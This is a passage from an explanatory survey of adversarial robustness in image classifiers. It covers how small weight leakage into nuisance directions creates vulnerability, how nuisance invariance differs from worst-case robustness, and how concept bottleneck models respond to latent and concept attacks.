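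A large gradient does not guarantee that the class will change, since units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a specific perturbation that turns a positive output negative by adding up the perpendicular parts of $w_i$ for all units with negative $u_i$ and subtracting those for all units with positive $u_i$. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so moving along this sum raises the input to every unit with negative $u_i$ and lowers it for every unit with positive $u_i$. The same direction works for every input with a positive output, and its opposite works for every input with a negative one, with only the length adjusted for each input.

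The perturbation is small compared with the input when $d$ is large, but the proof has sizeable constants. For a network with 100 hidden units and inputs of 150,528 numbers, as in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the theorem requires about 67,000 dimensions perpendicular to the data. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a technical limitation of the proof. If half the dimensions are perpendicular and a quarter of the units are active with the opposing sign, the theorem guarantees a perturbation of length at most 64 for an input whose output is 1. The input has a length of about 388 if its coordinates have magnitude around 1.

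*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) relates this weakness to the gap between the number of input coordinates and the number of dimensions in which the data vary, using a different proof for networks of the same type. The gap does not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations that move inputs off the data's surface, or "manifold".

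The leftover weights are random, so they differ from one network to the next. This would fit with *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), which bases an attack method on the premise that the off-manifold part of a perturbation tends to be specific to one model and transfers poorly to others.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

Starting with smaller weights should reduce the effect of the leftover weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that the perpendicular gradient is proportional to the scale of the initial weights, so dividing those weights by ten divides the gradient by ten.

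Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, has a similar effect. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, every training step multiplies the perpendicular weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $T$ steps they are $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times their original size. This can be slow. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights in a three-layer network, using handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They attacked 200 points with projected gradient descent and measured how large a perturbation it took to change the class. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, attacks outside the data subspace needed larger perturbations, and so did attacks with no restriction on direction. The perturbation size needed inside the subspace hardly changed. Smaller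 initial weights therefore make the network less sensitive to directions the data doesn't use, but do little against attacks along the directions in which the digits vary.

In a toy problem, a five-layer network with all layers trained classified seven points on a line in the plane. After ordinary training, its decision boundary (the surface where the predicted class changes) ran close to the line. With small initial weights or weight decay, the boundary was almost perpendicular to the line.

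Real images do not lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions capture 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 216 capture 95%. Each image has 3,072 coordinates, so the variance in most directions is tiny but usually not zero, and training changes the corresponding weights slightly. The theorem about frozen weights describes an idealised version of this case.

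### Margins in trained image classifiers

Measurements on convolutional networks appear to contradict this picture. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that networks place decision boundaries only along features that help distinguish the classes, and are approximately invariant in all other directions. They measure the margin, which is the length of the shortest change within a chosen set of directions that changes the predicted class. They estimate it with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for short adversarial perturbations but may miss the shortest, so the true margin may be smaller than reported.

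The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separates two classes and the other 99 contain only Gaussian noise. It compared a network with ten hidden layers, trained on 10,000 points, with logistic regression, a linear classifier. Both models had a median margin of about 2.5 along the separating direction, but their margins in the noise directions differed.

| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
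|---|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.36 | 38.3 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |

Even the linear classifier has finite margins in the noise directions, for a similar reason as in ridge regression. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this for a simplified version that takes one gradient step from zero. The weight on the separating direction grows in proportion to the number of training points $N$, because every point changes it in the same direction. The weight on each noise direction grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, because it is a sum of random contributions that partly cancel. The ratio of noise weight to separating weight therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ but never reaches zero.

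Nobody knows in advance which directions in images are discriminative, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more similar across frequencies, which suggests that the network also used fine detail.

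To check that these patterns came from the data, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For the digits and ImageNet, the large margins mostly moved to the low frequencies. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the high frequencies removed. It had large margins at high frequencies and still classified 89.67% of unfiltered test photographs correctly, compared with 93.03% for a network trained on unfiltered photographs. The network trained on unfiltered photographs classified only 27.45% correctly when the test images lacked high frequencies.

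Training can also erase a dependence that a network already has. In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on two copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and the other with only high. It classified 57.29% of the high-frequency test images correctly. After 30 more passes through the low-frequency copy alone, this fell to 10.01%, or chance level, and the margins at high frequencies became large. The old boundaries had caused no errors on the low-frequency images, so nothing in those images had penalised the boundaries.

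A direction with a large margin may still carry information about the class. In a second artificial data set, one direction separated the classes by a small gap, and another separated them by a widely spaced alternating pattern. When the gap was small enough, the network used the alternating pattern and was almost invariant to the first direction, although that direction alone was enough to classify every point. With a slightly larger gap, the network used the first direction instead.

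### Differences between the two set-ups

The filtered CIFAR-10 images lie in a linear subspace, as do the data of Melamed and colleagues, but the margins outside that subspace are large. Neither paper tests why, though several differences between the experiments could explain the large margins.

Weight decay is probably one factor in how closely trained models ignore nuisance directions. The main theorems of Melamed and colleagues assume no weight decay, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a strength of 0.0005 for all their CIFAR-10 networks. They trained each network for about 19,500 steps, with an average step size of about 0.1. They also used momentum, which carries over part of each previous step and here makes the decay about ten times as fast. Under these settings, a weight that received no gradient from the data would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its initial value.

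In a convolutional network, nearly all weights receive a gradient. The first layer applies the same small filters at every position, and these filters have no separate weights for the high frequencies of the whole image. Training on smooth images therefore also changes how the filters respond to fine detail. The frozen weights in the theorem belong to a fully connected layer, where every input coordinate has its own weight.

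Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' experiments on artificial data use no weight decay or convolutions, but the noise in their data varies in every direction. A network that relies on this noise makes mistakes on the training points, so gradient descent tends to reduce its weights on the noise. Training mistakes don't have this effect on weights along a direction in which all the training inputs are the same.

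The measured margin also depends on how many directions the search covers. Melamed and colleagues let the perturbation use every direction outside the data subspace at once, whereas the frequency measurements search one small block of frequencies at a time. In the artificial data, the network's median margin was 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise but 12.36 when the search covered all 99 noise directions. So even if the margin is large in every block of frequencies, it could be much smaller for an attacker who combines blocks.

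More recent measurements confirm that ordinary networks are vulnerable in many directions at once. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the class, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and with ordinary training even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. With adversarial training, the boundary was farther away and the perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth direction. The boundary was usually also close in random directions between the 50.

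Fifty directions are few compared with the 3,072 coordinates of an image, so the margins in most other directions could still be large. Paiton and colleagues also do not separate directions in which photographs vary from those in which they hardly vary, so we cannot tell from their distances how much of the vulnerability comes from leakage.

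## How nuisance invariance differs from worst-case robustness

Leakage can be tiny in each nuisance direction and still add up to a serious weakness. Suppose an input has one concept coordinate $z$ and 10,000 nuisance coordinates $t_1, \dots, t_{10000}$. The correct label is the sign of $z$, but the classifier outputs the sign of the score

$$s(x) = z + 0.01\sum_{i=1}^{10000} t_i.$$

At the input with $z = 1$ and every $t_i = 0$, the score is 1 and the output is correct.

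Nuisance invariance concerns changes of any length along a particular set of directions, here the 10,000 nuisance coordinates, while adversarial robustness concerns changes in every direction, including $z$, up to a maximum length. If the nuisance weights were exactly zero, a nuisance step of length one million would leave the score at 1, but we couldn't infer from that alone what a step of 0.1 in $z$ does.

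When the weights are not zero, the length of a nuisance step also matters. The leakage bound of Tang and colleagues grows in proportion to this length, so it guarantees a stable output only for steps up to a certain length. Approximate invariance therefore also needs a perturbation budget, though only within the nuisance directions.

### Random steps and worst-case steps

A nuisance step $v$ changes the score by $0.01\sum_i v_i$. If $v$ has length 1 and a random direction, its positive and negative entries mostly cancel. The sum then has a standard deviation of 1, so the score typically moves by about 0.01.

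The worst step of length 1 lowers every nuisance coordinate by 0.01. These changes all lower the score, so it falls by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$ and reaches the decision boundary. This drop is 100 times the typical effect of a random step.

If the leakage were exactly zero, the average and the worst case over nuisance steps would be the same. With any leakage, they can differ greatly. Suppose a tester adds random nuisance noise of length 10 to the input above. The score then varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the class changes only if the score moves by ten standard deviations, which has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. A million trials would almost certainly find no change of class, but an attacker can cause one with a nuisance step of length 1.

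Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. With $d$ input coordinates, noise in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the class. They also consider an attacker who picks the worst perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace, which must be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full space. This estimate is accurate when $m$ is in the hundreds, and much rougher for a single random direction.

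Searching even a small share of the directions is therefore a far better test than adding random noise. If the attacker can use 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only 10 times as long as the shortest one, for any $d$. For the logistic regression of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the formula predicts a margin of $38.3 \times \sqrt{99/3} \approx 220$ in a random three-dimensional subspace of the noise, which roughly matches the 193 they measured.

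For nonlinear classifiers, the result of Fawzi and colleagues requires a fairly flat decision boundary. At every point of the boundary, a ball with a radius at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the input to the boundary must fit on each side and touch that point. They report that its predictions were still accurate for several deep image classifiers of the time.

Adding input dimensions can widen the gap between a classifier's tolerance to random noise and its worst-case robustness, even when the classifier becomes no easier to attack. In a linear example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the shortest adversarial perturbation has length 0.1 regardless of the input dimension, but the tolerance to random noise grows with the dimension. At 2,500 dimensions, the noise tolerance is at least 15 times the length of that perturbation.

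### How much removing the leakage helps

An attacker need not stay within the nuisance directions. For a linear score with weights $w$, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has size

$$\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_2} \text{ in } \ell_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_1} \text{ in } \ell_\infty,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example, $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = \sqrt 2$ and $\|w\|_1 = 1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 101$. Projecting the input onto the concept coordinate before computing the score removes the 10,000 small weights and leaves $s = z$.

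| | With leakage | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Typical effect of a random nuisance step of length 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Worst effect of a nuisance step of length 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest change of class, $\ell_2$ | 0.71 | 1 |
| Smallest change of class, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0099 | 1 |

The improvement is a factor of 1.4 under the $\ell_2$ norm and 101 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The best $\ell_2$ attack lowers $z$ by 0.5 and each nuisance coordinate by 0.005, so half of its effect comes from leakage. The best $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers every coordinate by 0.0099, and 99% of its effect comes from leakage, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change all 10,000 coordinates by the full budget.

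With weaker leakage (nuisance weights of 0.001), the smallest $\ell_2$ change is 0.995, and removing the leakage barely increases it. But the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change is 0.091, and removing the leakage increases it by a factor of 11.

It is also hard to argue that attacks through leakage really change an input's meaning. Melamed and colleagues point out that a perturbation perpendicular to the data subspace moves an input farther from all real examples, including those of the class that the network now outputs. Several earlier defences used this fact by projecting inputs back onto the data's surface before classifying them. Such a projection doesn't stop an attacker from moving an input along the surface, just as the projection in the example doesn't stop an attacker from changing $z$.

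After projection, every successful attack changes the concept coordinate. This is harmless in the example, because the output changes exactly when the correct label does. But a concept coordinate that a real network computes from pixels only approximates the concept. If the coordinate is a score for horns, for instance, an attacker may be able to lower the score without altering the horns.

### The same output or the correct output

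Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack. All of them look at the output $h(x')$ on the changed input $x'$, but they compare it with different things:

- prediction change: $h(x') \neq h(x)$, the output on the original input;
- corrupted instance: $h(x') \neq o(x)$, the correct label of the original input;
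- error region: $h(x') \neq o(x')$, the correct label of the changed input.

Nuisance invariance requires a classifier's prediction to stay the same across the stated set of nuisance changes, while adversarial robustness requires that no perturbation within the budget reach the error region, where the prediction differs from the input's own true label. The usual formula for robust error instead counts corrupted instances, which are perturbed inputs whose prediction differs from the original label $y$.

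The definitions agree if the classifier is right about $x$ and no change within the budget alters the correct label. Otherwise they can differ greatly, even for a perfect classifier. Suppose the correct label is 1 when two particular input bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise, and the classifier computes exactly this rule. An attacker who can flip one bit can change the output from $(1,1)$ by clearing either bit, and from $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$ by changing the 0 to a 1. These are three of the four possible settings, so on uniformly random inputs the classifier's risk is 75% under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. Its error-region risk is zero because it labels every input correctly.

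Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on rules of this type and recommend the error region as the default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that this is difficult in practice because researchers usually have no labels for perturbed inputs, and it uses corrupted instances instead.

In the example with 10,000 nuisance coordinates, the correct label changes only when $z$ falls by 1, so the definitions agree for any budget below 1. The $\ell_2$ attack of length 0.71 leaves $z$ at 0.5 and causes a real error. With a budget of 1.5, the projected classifier counts as vulnerable under the corrupted-instance definition, even though it labels every input correctly.

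Even under the error-region definition, a classifier that makes occasional mistakes can be vulnerable to small changes in its input. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if the input consists of $n$ uniformly random bits and a classifier is wrong 1% of the time, an attacker who can flip about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits can raise the error to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips.

A classifier that ignores irrelevant bits is still subject to this result. If both the label and the classifier depend on only 100 of the 10,000 bits, the theorem applies to those 100 alone, with $n = 100$. Under the version of the bound that holds for every $n$, $1.52\sqrt{n}$, 15 flips are enough. Diochnos and colleagues caution that theorems like theirs do not cover the distributions that generate photographs or speech.

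### Neither property implies the other

A classifier can be exactly invariant to a large set of nuisances and still misclassify an input after a tiny adversarial change. Suppose the encoder keeps two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and ignores 10,000 others. The correct label is the sign of $z_1$, but the readout outputs the sign of $z_1 + 100z_2$. At $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, the score is 1, and no change to the ignored coordinates can affect it. Lowering $z_2$ by 0.0101 brings the score to $-0.01$, so the prediction becomes wrong even though the correct label hasn't changed.

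Here $z_2$ is a nuisance by the oracle's standard, but the classifier is not invariant to it. Someone listing the nuisances by hand can easily leave out such a coordinate, especially if it helps predict the label in the training data.

The leaky score above is an example of the opposite case. At $z = 1$ with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by at most $0.5 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 0.71$. The output stays correct, so the classifier is adversarially robust at that input and budget. But lowering every nuisance coordinate by 0.0101, a step of length 1.01, makes the score $-0.01$ and changes the output, so the classifier is not invariant to the nuisance directions.

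Invariance produces robustness when the classifier ignores every change the attacker is allowed to make. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white. If every pixel lies within 0.05 of 0 or 1, no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation smaller than 0.45 can change the rounded image or the classifier's output.

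The protection depends on which norm bounds the perturbation. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can put the whole change into one pixel and push that pixel across the threshold. The later layers then receive a different image, and they determine whether the output changes.

### Singular values and null spaces

The singular values of a matrix $A$ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a certain set of perpendicular input directions. The largest, $\sigma_{\max}$, limits how far a perturbation can move the representation:

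$$\|A(x+\delta) - Ax\| \le \sigma_{\max}\|\delta\|.$$

If the representation lies at distance $m$ from the readout's decision boundary, no input perturbation shorter than $m/\sigma_{\max}$ can change the class, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the representation map. Perturbations along directions with small nonzero singular values have little effect on the representation.

The largest singular value of a matrix governs sensitivity to perturbations, while the smallest singular value and the null space govern invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues observe that, for a general matrix, these quantities are not tied to one another. For example, a map that multiplies three input coordinates by 100, 1 and 0 is exactly invariant to the third coordinate, but a change of 0.01 in the first moves the representation by 1. Replacing the factor 100 with 1 makes the map 100 times less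 sensitive in the worst case but does not change its null space.

A classifier's robustness depends on the encoder's largest singular value relative to the representation's distance from the readout's boundary, not on the singular value alone. Multiplying the encoder by 100 and having the readout divide by 100 scales every singular value by 100 but leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged.

In the 10,000-coordinate example, the score is a matrix with one row, $(1, 0.01, \dots, 0.01)$. Its only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt 2$, and its null space has 10,000 dimensions. After projection, the row is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the singular value is 1. Removing the leakage rotates the null space towards the nuisance directions but doesn't change its dimension.

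The leaky score therefore stays the same under some changes that should alter it. One direction in its null space is $(1, -0.01, \dots, -0.01)$, along which the leakage cancels the rise in the concept coordinate. Subtracting twice this vector from the input gives $z = -1$ and $t_i = 0.02$. The correct label is now negative, but the score is still $-1 + 0.01 \times 200 = 1$. This perturbation has length 2.83 and produces an invariance-based adversarial example. The same leakage also permits sensitivity-based adversarial examples, in which the output changes although the correct label does not.

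Jacobsen and colleagues found both failures in one classifier for the two-spheres task, here with radii 1 and 1.3 and with ten of the 500 coordinates hidden from the classifier. As in the earlier version, an attacker can move inner points to the outer sphere through the hidden coordinates without changing the output. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere and shift some of its length into the hidden coordinates while keeping it on the sphere. The computed length then falls below the threshold, and the output changes to "inner" although the label is still "outer". Each attack fails on the other sphere, so a test that used only one attack would miss the other failure.

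### When projection costs nothing

Projection improved every worst-case figure in the example, but in general the discarded coordinates might help a model resist attacks. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) prove in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* that these coordinates cannot help under certain conditions.

Their setting is regression, where the target $y$ is a number. In a multi-index model, the expected target depends on the input only through $k$ directions, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = g(U^\top x)$, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors. As before, $z = U^\top x$ stands for the concept coordinates and $t$ for the rest. The adversarial risk of a predictor $f$ is

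$$\mathrm{AR}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\left(f(x+\delta) - y\right)^2\right].$$

The main assumption is that $y$ and $z$ are jointly independent of $t$. Given any predictor $f$, let $h$ be its average over the nuisance coordinates,

$$h(z) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid U^\top x = z].$$

Theorem 1 states that if the class contains a predictor with the lowest adversarial risk, averaging it in this way gives a predictor that uses only $z$ and whose adversarial risk is no higher. The proof shows that $\mathrm{AR}(h(U^\top\cdot)) \le \mathrm{AR}(f)$ for every $f$.

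We can weaken the attacker on $f$ until the attack is the same as the one on $h$. We first forbid changes to the nuisance coordinates, then require the attacker to choose $\delta$ using only $z$ and $y$, not $t$. Neither restriction can raise the risk of $f$.

For a fixed change of the concept coordinates to $z'$, the average squared error of $f$ over $t$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[(f(z',t) - y)^2\right] = (h(z') - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_t\left(f(z',t)\right).$$

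The variance is never negative, so $h$ does at least as well as $f$ against the weakened attacker. Nuisance changes do not affect the output of $h$, so a full-strength attacker can do no more damage to it than the weakened one. Independence matters because the distribution of $t$ must be the same at $z'$ as at $z$, whatever the value of $y$.

In the running example, suppose all coordinates are independent standard Gaussians, the target is $y = z$, and the leaky score is used to predict $y$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the leaky score's adversarial risk is 2.63. Averaging this score over $t$ gives $z$, whose adversarial risk is 0.25.

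The theorem compares the best predictors for a given budget, so the readout still needs training against attacks. The prediction $z$ is perfect without an attacker, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ its adversarial risk is 1, which the prediction $0.5z$ reduces to 0.90. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the risk of $z$ is 4, and the best linear readout gives $z$ a weight of zero, with a risk of 1.

A large input dimension does not protect against adversarial perturbations. The typical length of $x$ grows like $\sqrt d$, but Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that a step of length $\varepsilon$ along a concept direction always moves the readout's input by $\varepsilon$. They also stress that the $k$ relevant directions may be easy or hard to exploit. Adversarial training of the readout can favour the harder ones, if there are any.

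Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues turn the theorem into a training method for a network with one hidden layer. Ordinary training finds the relevant directions and sets the first layer, and adversarial training then sets only the output weights. They prove that the number of examples needed for the second step does not depend on $d$. The first step takes roughly $d$ examples for a polynomial of one direction, and their guarantee for a suitable polynomial of several directions requires about $d^2$.

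In small experiments with 100 input dimensions, 100 hidden units and a budget of 1, this order of training gave lower adversarial error than adversarially training all layers from a random start. The target depended on a single direction, and the benefit appeared both when the network was given that direction and when it estimated the direction through ordinary training. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave open what representation a network learns when all its layers are trained adversarially.

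The theorem's argument can be adapted from squared loss to any loss, including the error rate of a classifier. Instead of averaging $f$ over the nuisance coordinates, we freeze them at a value $t_0$ and use the predictor $f(z, t_0)$. Independence implies that the average adversarial risk of these frozen predictors, over random $t_0$, equals the risk of $f$ against an attacker who changes only the concept coordinates. Some frozen predictor therefore does at least as well as $f$ does against the full attack.

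### Correlated nuisances and other norms

Independence and the $\ell_2$ budget are harder to give up, as Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show with examples restricted to linear predictors. In their first example, the input is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the target is one coordinate, $y = u^\top x$. When the attack matters enough to change the best weights, they take the form

$$w = (\Sigma + cI)^{-1}\Sigma u, \qquad c > 0.$$

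These weights point along $u$ only if the concept coordinate is uncorrelated with the others.

This is the formula for ridge regression. The attacker's effect grows with the length of the weight vector, so the attack budget acts as the ridge penalty and produces the same kind of leakage as in the previous section.

Suppose $z$ and a single nuisance coordinate $t$ both have variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and $\varepsilon = 1$. The best linear predictor that uses only $z$ gives it a weight of 0.5 and has an adversarial risk of 0.90. A predictor with weights of about 0.47 on $z$ and 0.17 on $t$ has a risk of 0.81. The two weight vectors have almost the same length, so the attacker can move both predictions about equally far, but the second predictor fits $y$ better. So when the background in photographs is correlated with the animal, ignoring the background may reduce robustness somewhat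 on photographs with that same correlation.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projection can increase adversarial risk even when all coordinates are independent. Suppose the concept is spread over all 10,001 coordinates, with $u = (1, 0.01, \dots, 0.01)/\sqrt 2$ and $y = u^\top x$, and let $\varepsilon = 0.02$. By shifting every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the attacker can move the concept coordinate by $0.02 \times \|u\|_1 \approx 1.43$, which is more than its standard deviation of 1. The best linear readout of the concept coordinate then gives it zero weight and has an adversarial risk of 1. A predictor that multiplies the first input coordinate by 0.707 and ignores the rest has an adversarial risk of only 0.52.

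The proof fails in this $\ell_\infty$ example because it first limits the attacker to steps along the concept direction. Under $\ell_2$, that restriction does not reduce how far the attacker can move the concept coordinate, but here it reduces the distance from 1.43 to 0.028. If the concept is a single input coordinate, as in the running example, the restriction does not reduce this distance under either norm, and the theorem's conclusion holds for both.

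Both counterexamples work only when the budget is large enough, because their targets contain no noise. The weights $u$ remain optimal up to $\varepsilon \approx 0.64$ in the correlated example and $\varepsilon \approx 0.008$ in the $\ell_\infty$ one. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues claim that the $\ell_\infty$ weights differ from $u$ when the budget is sufficiently small, but their printed risk formulas omit a factor of $\varepsilon$ from the cross term. If the target does contain noise, the best weights differ from $u$ at any positive budget. Their paper leaves open which low-dimensional representation is best under an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

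## How small input changes reach the concepts

The theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues applies when the concept coordinates are projections of the input. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in the input then changes the concept coordinates by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound need not hold for an encoder that computes concepts from pixels, so a small change to a photograph can cause a large change in a concept score.

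For example, suppose a score for horns is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph, followed by a sigmoid function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Every weight is 0.01 or $-0.01$. An attacker who shifts each number by 1/255 of its range, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, raises the sum by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

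This is enough to raise the horn score from 0.05 to 0.95, although no input value changes by more than one step on the usual 256-level scale. The readout may be sensible, but the score it uses now wrongly indicates horns.

### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, such as the earlier one for X-rays, decides from concepts that people have named and annotated. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the usual training objective, which in the notation used here is

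$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x), c\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, and the second penalises predicted concepts that differ from the annotations $c$. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The design is attractive partly because a person can correct a wrong concept by hand, and the readout then computes a new label.

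Neither term rewards the model for keeping its concept scores stable when the input changes slightly. Sinha and Zhang describe three attacks, introduced by Sinha, Huai and colleagues in 2023, that target the concepts. Erasure removes a concept the model had detected, and introduction adds one that is absent. Confounding does both at once, so the model swaps some concepts for others. All three change the input but aim to leave the predicted label unchanged.

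An erasure attack on an X-ray model could therefore hide the bone spurs without changing the predicted severity. The output is still correct, so this is not a failure of adversarial robustness, but it harms a doctor who relies on the listed findings. An attacker who wants a wrong label can exploit the same weakness by changing the concepts with the most weight in the readout.

### Latent changes and swapped concepts

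Earlier studies disagreed about whether a concept bottleneck makes a classifier more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the disagreement comes from mixing different kinds of perturbation and different measures of robustness. They compare a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network, using an image generator that lets them control what changes.

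The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code $z$, into an image. Partway through, an added component translates the generator's internal features into a vector of concepts and back again. Each concept has a pair of coordinates, one for "present" and one for "absent". This set-up allows two kinds of change:

- A geometric perturbation adds noise of length at most $\varepsilon$ to $z$, which changes the image continuously.
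- A semantic perturbation picks $\tau$ concepts at random and swaps the two coordinates of each, so that a present concept becomes absent or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues measure how many of the generator's concepts flip, how often each classifier's prediction flips, and how far the bottleneck model's concept vector moves. They test only images on which both classifiers initially agree.

On images of 200 bird species, with 15 concepts, even small changes often altered the prediction. Latent noise with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ flipped 0.4 concepts on average and changed 27.1% of the standard model's predictions and 31.4% of the bottleneck model's. Swapping one concept changed 42.7% and 45.0%, respectively. The bottleneck model was less stable at all nine settings, but only the difference at five swapped concepts was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

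These flips are not all errors, because swapping a concept can change the correct label. A bird with a different beak may be a different species, in which case the prediction should change. The same applies to latent noise that flips concepts in the image. "Semantic perturbation" therefore has a different meaning here from the one used so far.

The number of flipped concepts did not determine how often predictions changed. Latent noise that flipped 2.1 concepts on average changed 76.6% of the bottleneck model's predictions, while swapping two concepts changed 60.9%. The noise also moved the model's own concept vector farther, by 3.26 compared with 2.57 for the swap. The encoder therefore responds to more than the concepts the generator switched.

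### Certificates in latent and concept space

Random perturbations can miss the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also compute certificates with randomized smoothing. This method replaces a classifier with a majority vote over many noisy copies of its input. In latent space, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, no latent change shorter than

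$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the majority, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.128. In practice, the vote shares come from 1,000 noisy copies, so the calculation uses cautious bounds on them.

The noise flips each concept independently with probability $\rho$, and the certificate gives the number of further flips that cannot change the majority. This is demanding even when only one concept is attacked. If $\rho = 0.1$, the attack reduces the share of noisy copies with that concept's original value from 90% to 10%.

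In the worst case, the winning class holds all the votes from the 90% and only the remaining $p_A - 0.9$ from the 10%. After the attack, the first group shrinks to a ninth of its size and the second grows ninefold, so the class's share becomes

$$0.1 + 9(p_A - 0.9).$$

This exceeds one half only if $p_A$ is above 94.4%. On the bird images, hardly any predictions reached this level. The average certified number of flips was 0.002 for the standard model and 0.001 for the bottleneck model, even though about 95% of the majority votes matched the original prediction.

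Zhang and colleagues used gradient-based attacks to search for the worst small change to the latent code or concept vector. The table compares both models on the bird images.

| Test | Standard model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions changed by latent noise, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Predictions changed by five swapped concepts | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Average certified latent radius, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.103 | 0.092 |
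| Accuracy under latent attack, budget 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy under concept attack, budget 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |

The bottleneck model did better against worst-case latent changes, but slightly worse under random ones and worse against direct attacks on the generator's concepts. Majority voting raised its accuracy under the concept attack from 60.5% to 71%, but reduced its accuracy on unattacked images from 100% to 82.5%.

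The choice of task mattered more than the bottleneck. With ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts, swapping ten concepts changed only about 6% of either model's predictions. When Zhang and colleagues added ten similar classes, latent noise with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ changed 8.0% of the standard model's predictions and 6.1% of the bottleneck model's. With DenseNet-161 as the underlying network, the order reversed, with 6.7% for the standard model and 9.9% for the bottleneck model, so the bottleneck alone doesn't explain the apparent advantage.

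All these perturbations pass through the generator. An attacker who edits pixels directly can also make images that the generator would never produce, and Zhang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

### Do harder concept attacks mean harder input attacks?

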